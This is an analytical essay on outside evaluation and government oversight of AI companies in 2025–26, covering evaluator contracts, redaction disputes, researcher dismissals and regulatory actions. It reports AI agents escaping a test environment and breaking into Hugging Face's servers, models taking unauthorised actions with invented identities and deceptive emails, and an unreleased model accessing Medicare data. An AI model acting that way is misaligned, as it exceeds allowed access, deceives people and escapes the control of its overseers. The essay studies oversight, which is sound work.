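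| Iran, 2025–26 | No | Yes | Doubtful | Limited | Partly | Yes, once | Disputed | Many undamaged sites, then only Bushehr |
| South Africa, from 1993 | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Some | Accepted freely | No | Yes | Almost everything that survived |
| Syria, 2013–24 | At first | At first | Partly | Strong | On paper | No | Disputed | The declared stockpile |
| Syria, 2025–26 | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Some | Accepted freely | No | Yes | Hidden sites and munitions |
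| Open Skies, 2002–20 | No | No | Partly | Strong for the US | No | No | No separate inspectorate | Most flights |

The table has too few cases to establish what causes inspections to succeed. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and the table has eight rows. The rows are also not independent, since Iraq and Syria each supply two, and the United States and Russia appear in most of them. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which can influence the entries. A reader who thinks inspections failed in Iraq in 2003 because the United States had already chosen war will rate the reward lower than one who thinks Saddam could still have avoided war.

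In the table, South Africa and Syria after Assad cooperated most fully. Both governments wanted to settle the question, and nobody had to threaten them. The parties imposing the inspections were also united, and everyone accepted the inspectors, but this agreement may have been a result of the cooperation rather than its cause, since governments have little to quarrel about when the inspected party hands over what they ask for.

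## AI companies and their outside evaluators, 2025–2026

AI companies invite outside evaluators in, as South Africa did with inspectors, but usually keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Each company negotiates separately with each evaluator, so two evaluators at the same company may work under different rules.

### How voluntary evaluation works

AI companies normally choose their own evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, surveyed developers about their outside testers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and three private organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given them early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. OpenAI says it makes such testing open-ended and lets outside teams use their own methods. For its GPT-5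 model, the subjects tested included deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that took part in most of the events of autumn 2026. It is funded by donations and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies supply access to their models and the tokens (units of use) needed to test them. A company that dislikes METR's findings can stop inviting METR to evaluate its models.

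Control over publication varies. One contract seen by Reuters barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Evaluators can still openly criticize a company under such terms. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR said the report did not adequately support this conclusion and agreed with it only because of other evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

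In reviews like this, the company writes the argument and the evaluator checks it. METR also makes its own assessments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR used models and information that several companies had shared to judge whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

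### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its records of the attack. The reviewers had planned two days for the review but needed six, spread over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

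OpenAI then redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

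That admission is the best direct evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. It does not show that they suppressed or softened a particular finding, and investigators who wanted to please OpenAI would be unlikely to have volunteered it. UNSCOM's inspectors, by contrast, did not have to worry that a harsh report would end inspections everywhere else, because the Security Council had ordered their inspections.

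### Two pledges and an open letter

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would have embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

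Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI added that companies could protect sensitive information and should agree with evaluators on scope and access before testing began.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay Accenture with its own money while saying that pooled or government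 money would be better.

Anthropic's definition of independence is hard to meet. The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that one client's fees may not make it dependent. METR takes no fees but depends on companies for access.

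That month, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The letter did not bind the companies, and evaluators could still accept less. The White House accord that both companies signed at the end of September included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

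### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks. They said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

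These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic was describing its current talks, so it could have taken a tougher position three days earlier. It also confirmed that new evaluators would need approval, so it wanted a form of editorial control over at least those evaluators less than a month after Amodei had argued against it. Whether OpenAI asked for more than redactions is uncertain, because the only evidence is conflicting statements from anonymous sources and OpenAI.

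On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic and METR announced an agreement the next day. Reuters reported both the proposal and the agreement in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While these talks continued, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October it said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the accusations included passing material to an outside AI safety organisation.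 Neither the information nor the organisation was publicly identified.

The three researchers gave a different account a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job," as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

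Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, and denied leaking any. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

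OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three fired researchers described in their letter, but it did not say what the breach was. Financial Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Contact with outside safety groups seems to have played some part in the dismissals, but an employee could be authorised to talk to METR and still share something he should not have. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but its silence makes its account impossible to check. Korbak and Balesni each worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR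 six weeks later.

The dismissals could make evaluations less useful even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Its remaining employees know that the company dismissed three colleagues over sensitive information, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so the safest course for an employee who talks to an evaluator is to say less.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at roughly the level of its own risk assessment teams. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, a leak would be damaging, and such details seldom matter to risk. When they do matter, staff can share them with METR with explicit approval.

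Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories that the contract defines. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information falls into one of the categories.

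Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow inquiry and must approve the report before publication. Evaluators in the middle tier get more access and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier, with restricted rights to publish, but it had seen a lot of material in an earlier pilot review. Anthropic gave it an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of additional material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions.

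OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November:

- Apollo Research would put six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether its models could covertly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two had also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
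- Transluce would look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire would study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares the terms. Apollo described its terms in detail, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For OpenAI's other three evaluators, the entries on redactions, disclosure and final say are based on the general policies that OpenAI stated in September and October, and individual contracts might differ.

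| Agreement | Access | Staff interviews | Redactions | Right to disclose limits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff, with three exclusions | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague working on risk | Only in categories defined in advance | Yes, and METR may dispute redactions | METR on publishing, Anthropic on what fits a category |
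| Anthropic and new evaluators | What Anthropic thinks a narrow inquiry needs | As Anthropic allows | Anything, since it must approve the report | With approval | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Yes, with limits on publishing what staff say | Confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but not because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how redactions affect the conclusions | Apollo on its conclusions, OpenAI on confirming what staff say |
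| OpenAI and METR | Samples of models, outputs and monitoring records from one training run | Discussions with responsible staff | Confidential information | Yes, for major redactions | METR on priorities within the agreed scope |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | Discussions with responsible staff | Confidential information | Yes, for major redactions | Both on scope, Transluce on findings |
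| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal workings of models in training | Discussions with responsible staff | Confidential information | Yes, for major redactions | Both on scope, Goodfire on findings |

The strangest of these terms restricts how Apollo can use interviews. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against publishing an offhand or mistaken remark as a finding. But when an employee reports something damaging, Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and OpenAI could probably guess who had spoken, a risk few employees would welcome so soon after the dismissals.

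Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not provide employee-level access. OpenAI had presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. It also described them as a first phase, with further embedded work to come, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

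If Altman's words committed OpenAI to match Anthropic, the November agreements are a case of selective compliance with a public promise, because OpenAI admitted evaluators but gave them less than he had pledged. The case would be stronger if OpenAI went no further than this first phase. Anthropic had also begun with one evaluator in its highest tier and kept the others on more restrictive terms, but it had given METR roughly what Amodei promised.

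Goodfire is the least like an inspectorate. Mowshowitz compares its work to contracting and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea. Its research may make OpenAI's models safer, but its findings should carry less weight than those of an organisation whose main task is to check OpenAI's claims.

### METR's study of Anthropic

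On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said the study had begun well before the company's pledge and was separate from the work of its embedded evaluators. The study's older terms were looser for Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

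Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it had access to, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the processing power used to train models), staff surveys, internal documents and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic set limits on the interviews beforehand to exclude particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases it withheld relevant information.

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined index of tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought that Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained most of the current acceleration.

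Some of the supporting evidence is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR drew such figures from informal polls and interviews, and it called the staff's reports hard to interpret. Even if employees feel twelve times as productive at their own tasks, the company's models are not necessarily improving twelve times as fast.

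The public could not check much of the rest. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

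Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress again. METR had found no significant ones for the next twelve months, but said its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers of the public version have less information than METR had when it was still changing its mind, so they have to trust its judgement on whether progress will slow.

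McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would show other developers how to speed up, and so increase the danger METR was warning about. This risk is real, and greater than in most audits, because information about how a company speeds up its research is itself useful to other developers. Anthropic also benefits commercially from this secrecy, so an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

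Despite the redactions, METR reached conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report also revealed a difference in wording. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and added in the private version that exceeding that factor overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

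How much the public learns depends on more than contract terms. On 20 October METR had published a review of another part of the August report, on the danger of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR wrote that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards worked. Anthropic seems to have guarded information about how to build better AI faster, which the November study described, more closely than the information about safety weaknesses in the October review. That fits the reason it gave. The narrower terms in its new contract with METR might have saved some of the missing evidence, but only if Anthropic had agreed that the evidence lay outside the permitted categories.

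### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. A description of how to bypass a monitoring system, for example, could help an attacker as well as a regulator. Anthropic also says that other information, such as how it trains models, is commercially sensitive. Reuters reports that both companies also fear that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees observe embedded evaluators, and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time.

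Evaluators have safeguards against the leaks that companies fear, though the companies must partly trust that these work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. Anthropic's contract goes further and separates the six embedded staff from the rest of METR.

Critics mainly object that the companies judge their own claims of secrecy. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can also be what companies consider crucial intellectual property. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost" and warned that control over access gives companies leverage over what evaluators report.

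Observers from the company would also defeat the purpose of the private interviews that METR wants. A better approach would borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to settle inspectors' doubts by other means. A company that redacts key evidence could let a second evaluator, bound by equally strict confidentiality, examine it and say whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion.

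Six people could not read everything, even with full access. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs countered in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up. John Strand, who runs another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right if readers treat METR's early findings as samples rather than as proof that there are no problems.

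### Separate contracts and common terms

A company that faces several evaluators can offer them different terms, just as Iraq offered different governments different reasons to relent. Evaluators can lose bargaining power as a result, because if one refuses a poor contract, the company may hire another that accepts it and still say that outsiders have evaluated its models. Unlike those governments, however, evaluators only inspect and do not impose sanctions, so a disagreement among them cannot block sanctions.

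Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator values access on good terms at 3, access on poor terms at 2 and no access at 0. The company wants at least one evaluation and offers poor terms to two evaluators. If both refuse, the company improves its offer and each gets 3. If only one refuses, it gets 0 and the company works with the other. If an evaluator thinks the other will refuse with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from refusing and 2 from accepting, so refusing is the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

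Common minimum terms would help by making each evaluator more confident that the others will also refuse anything less. But if being the only evaluator with access were worth more, say 4, each would do better to accept, whatever the other did, and evaluators would need a binding commitment rather than a public letter. If the terms are too demanding, the company may decide to do without evaluation, the outcome METR and Redwood had in mind when they edited their report on Hugging Face.

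The events of October fit this picture only loosely. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly still wanted strict editorial control after more than 200 researchers had signed the letter, so the letter did not settle the matter. Anthropic then softened its position, before Reuters published its account of the talks. METR's standing, the letter, Amodei's own promise and the attention that followed the dismissals may all have contributed.

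Splitting the questions among evaluators has drawbacks as well. OpenAI's four evaluators each examine a part of its work, so reassuring answers from all four would not show that the whole company is safe. Concluding that it is would be the abstraction error that Brundage and his colleagues warn about. But Apollo and METR have different skills, and both will examine whether OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour, so one may notice what the other misses. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators in its highest tier, each publishing its own analysis.

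No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI used separate contracts or separate questions to divide evaluators. Differences in expertise, fear of leaks and caution towards newcomers can explain both practices. The evaluators were also not very united to begin with, since they had worked under individual contracts for years. Some of the terms could still divide them unintentionally. METR, for example, already has access that newer evaluators lack, so it has less to gain from contesting the newer evaluators' terms. A company-wide ban on working for a rival would have been more harmful, because each evaluator would have had to choose one company and nobody could have compared several. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company insisted on such a ban.

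Separate contracts can even help evaluators if they are public. Because Anthropic had announced what it gave METR, Mowshowitz could say that OpenAI had given less. Common terms could require every company to publish its contracts, and every evaluator to state in its reports what it asked for, what the company refused and how far the conclusions depend on redacted evidence. They could also move the final decision on redactions from the company to a neutral reviewer, bound to secrecy, who would decide whether publishing a passage would help attackers or rivals. Anthropic has so far let METR criticise its redactions but not overrule them.

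## AI companies facing several governments, 2025–2026

METR sees only what a company agrees to show it, but some governments can compel a company to hand over documents. A large AI developer answers to several governments with widely differing powers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments but have no legal power to obtain them. American states can investigate a company and take it to court.

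| Authority | What it can demand | What it can only request | What it can do about a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to test a model | Signing the code of practice, informal talks | Fine the developer, or in extreme cases restrict or recall a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Access to models | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | Early versions of models | Nothing |
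| State attorneys general | Documents, by subpoena | Informal answers | Sue |
| State courts | Evidence, and obedience to their orders | Nothing | Impose penalties |
| Australian parliamentary committee | Evidence from witnesses in Australia | Evidence from executives abroad | Criticise, and recommend new laws |

### The European code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of models that could cause widespread harm must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

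OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, as UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reports. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta and xAI were allowed to decline, but the law still applies to them. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the requirements on transparency and copyright, and Meta has to do so for every requirement that applies to it. According to UGGC Avocats, the Commission promised stricter checks on companies that did not sign. xAI's decision to accept only one chapter might satisfy people who worry about dangerous AI and disappoint authors who worry about copyright. But it could not set one enforcer against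 another, because the AI Office enforces both sets of rules.

Signing the code is also weak evidence of good conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Its agents attacked Hugging Face the same month.

### The Commission's information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

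OpenAI and Anthropic had cooperated more, but they also received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the EU AI Office wrote to them because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that had broken into three outside organisations.

Lawyers describe the legal force of the AI Office's requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding and says a company risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its reply is misleading. Separate rules for general-purpose models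 let the Commission require documents, so the title alone does not make these requests optional.

Legal experts also dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the market, and unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face attack. A company could therefore answer every question about its products, refuse to discuss its internal tests, and argue that it had complied.

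By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48. The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who answered fully. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it. These may eventually let it check some of the replies itself.

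### Testing by the British and American institutes

The American centre depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In 2025 OpenAI had named the American centre and the British institute among its outside testers.

In June President Trump ordered officials to design another voluntary scheme. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

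The companies at a White House meeting accepted the scheme in August, but the administration did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials wanted models as close to launch as possible instead of early versions. The scheme seems to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, including several of the Chinese models that most worry Washington.

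In July 2026 the British institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important safeguards against cyberattacks. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They invented identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed shows what it could do if they failed, while testing a nearly finished model shows more about what customers will receive but leaves the developer less time to fix problems. American officials reportedly asked for nearly finished models, so the difference in access does not show that companies favoured Britain. Nobody has published a comparison of what one company gave the two institutes for the same model.

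The British tests also give companies a fair argument for limiting access, because a government can harm outsiders while testing a dangerous model, just as a developer can.

### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called "self-policing". Each company would:

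- monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for fixing what they find.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. A company could meet both dates without showing the auditor anything important, because the accord does not specify what auditors must see or publish.

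State laws give outsiders firmer requirements to check companies against. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The state can seek penalties if a developer misleads the public about catastrophic risks or violates its own framework. But the law does not require an independent audit, so a developer can comply by disclosing that it used little outside help. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

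Therefore, neither the accord nor California requires auditors, though the accord asks for them and California does require disclosure. A company that uses auditors and also makes the disclosures gives the public more than it would by doing only one. But a company could also do the minimum under each and claim to have satisfied two governments.

### OpenAI's evidence in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company says the model accessed no personal health records.

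An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

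OpenAI's delay did not break a mandatory reporting rule for AI incidents, because Australia had none. OpenAI eventually disclosed the breach, although it might have been able to hide it permanently. But it controlled when Australia learned of the breach, so the government could not investigate for about a month. OpenAI then became quicker to report. Kwon said it had told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

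Anthropic told the same committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia, but the committee could not verify this. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said that OpenAI had been inventing a standard for its voluntary disclosures, and that a law would set "clear expectations".

The EU already requires developers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI notified it of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The notification may show that a legal duty makes a difference, but the attack became public within days, so OpenAI had much less to gain by keeping quiet.

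### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of the month. He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. He says in the complaint that the company sent him little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and several dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The wording comes from a CyberScoop report quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. According to the attorney general's office, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those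 incidents.

If that account is right, OpenAI replied to the subpoena but withheld most of the requested information. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI may not have had all the answers. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. That would explain gaps about incidents OpenAI had yet to examine, but not why it withheld details of those it had already counted.

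OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published a technical report and an independent one, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The independent report is useful evidence, but OpenAI had redacted it and chosen who would write it, and Bonta wanted answers to his own questions.

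The fines alone would hardly affect OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court might count many more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement separately. California is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and an order to change its practices, and either could cost far more.

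Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court granted it, OpenAI would need an auditor's involvement to continue that work, a condition no private evaluator could impose.

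### Whether the companies divided the authorities

The authorities disagreed before any of these cases arose. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. In 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California has opposed such efforts, as its Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows.

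Under the counterfactual test, the question is whether the lenient authority would have been strict if the companies had refused everything. No large developer has done that, so the closest evidence is what governments did after the attacks of summer 2026. The evidence is imperfect because the companies had lost control of their agents but had not refused inspection, yet the attacks gave every government a reason to demand more. The AI Office sent its requests, and Bonta joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate. The White House chose a voluntary accord, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two federal agencies. Partial cooperation therefore probably does not explain that choice.

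Companies influenced federal policy more clearly by lobbying. In late May, the White House cancelled the signing of a draft order after pressure from Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical order within days or weeks, so the lobbying may have achieved little beyond delay. The administration was also already divided. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a model, and describes the final 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

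By giving the government access voluntarily, the companies may still have helped keep the federal scheme voluntary. If the leading developers had all refused to let the government test their models, the officials who wanted 90 days would have had a stronger case for making testing mandatory. The companies' cooperation could have prevented a stricter policy without causing any disagreement between Washington and the states.

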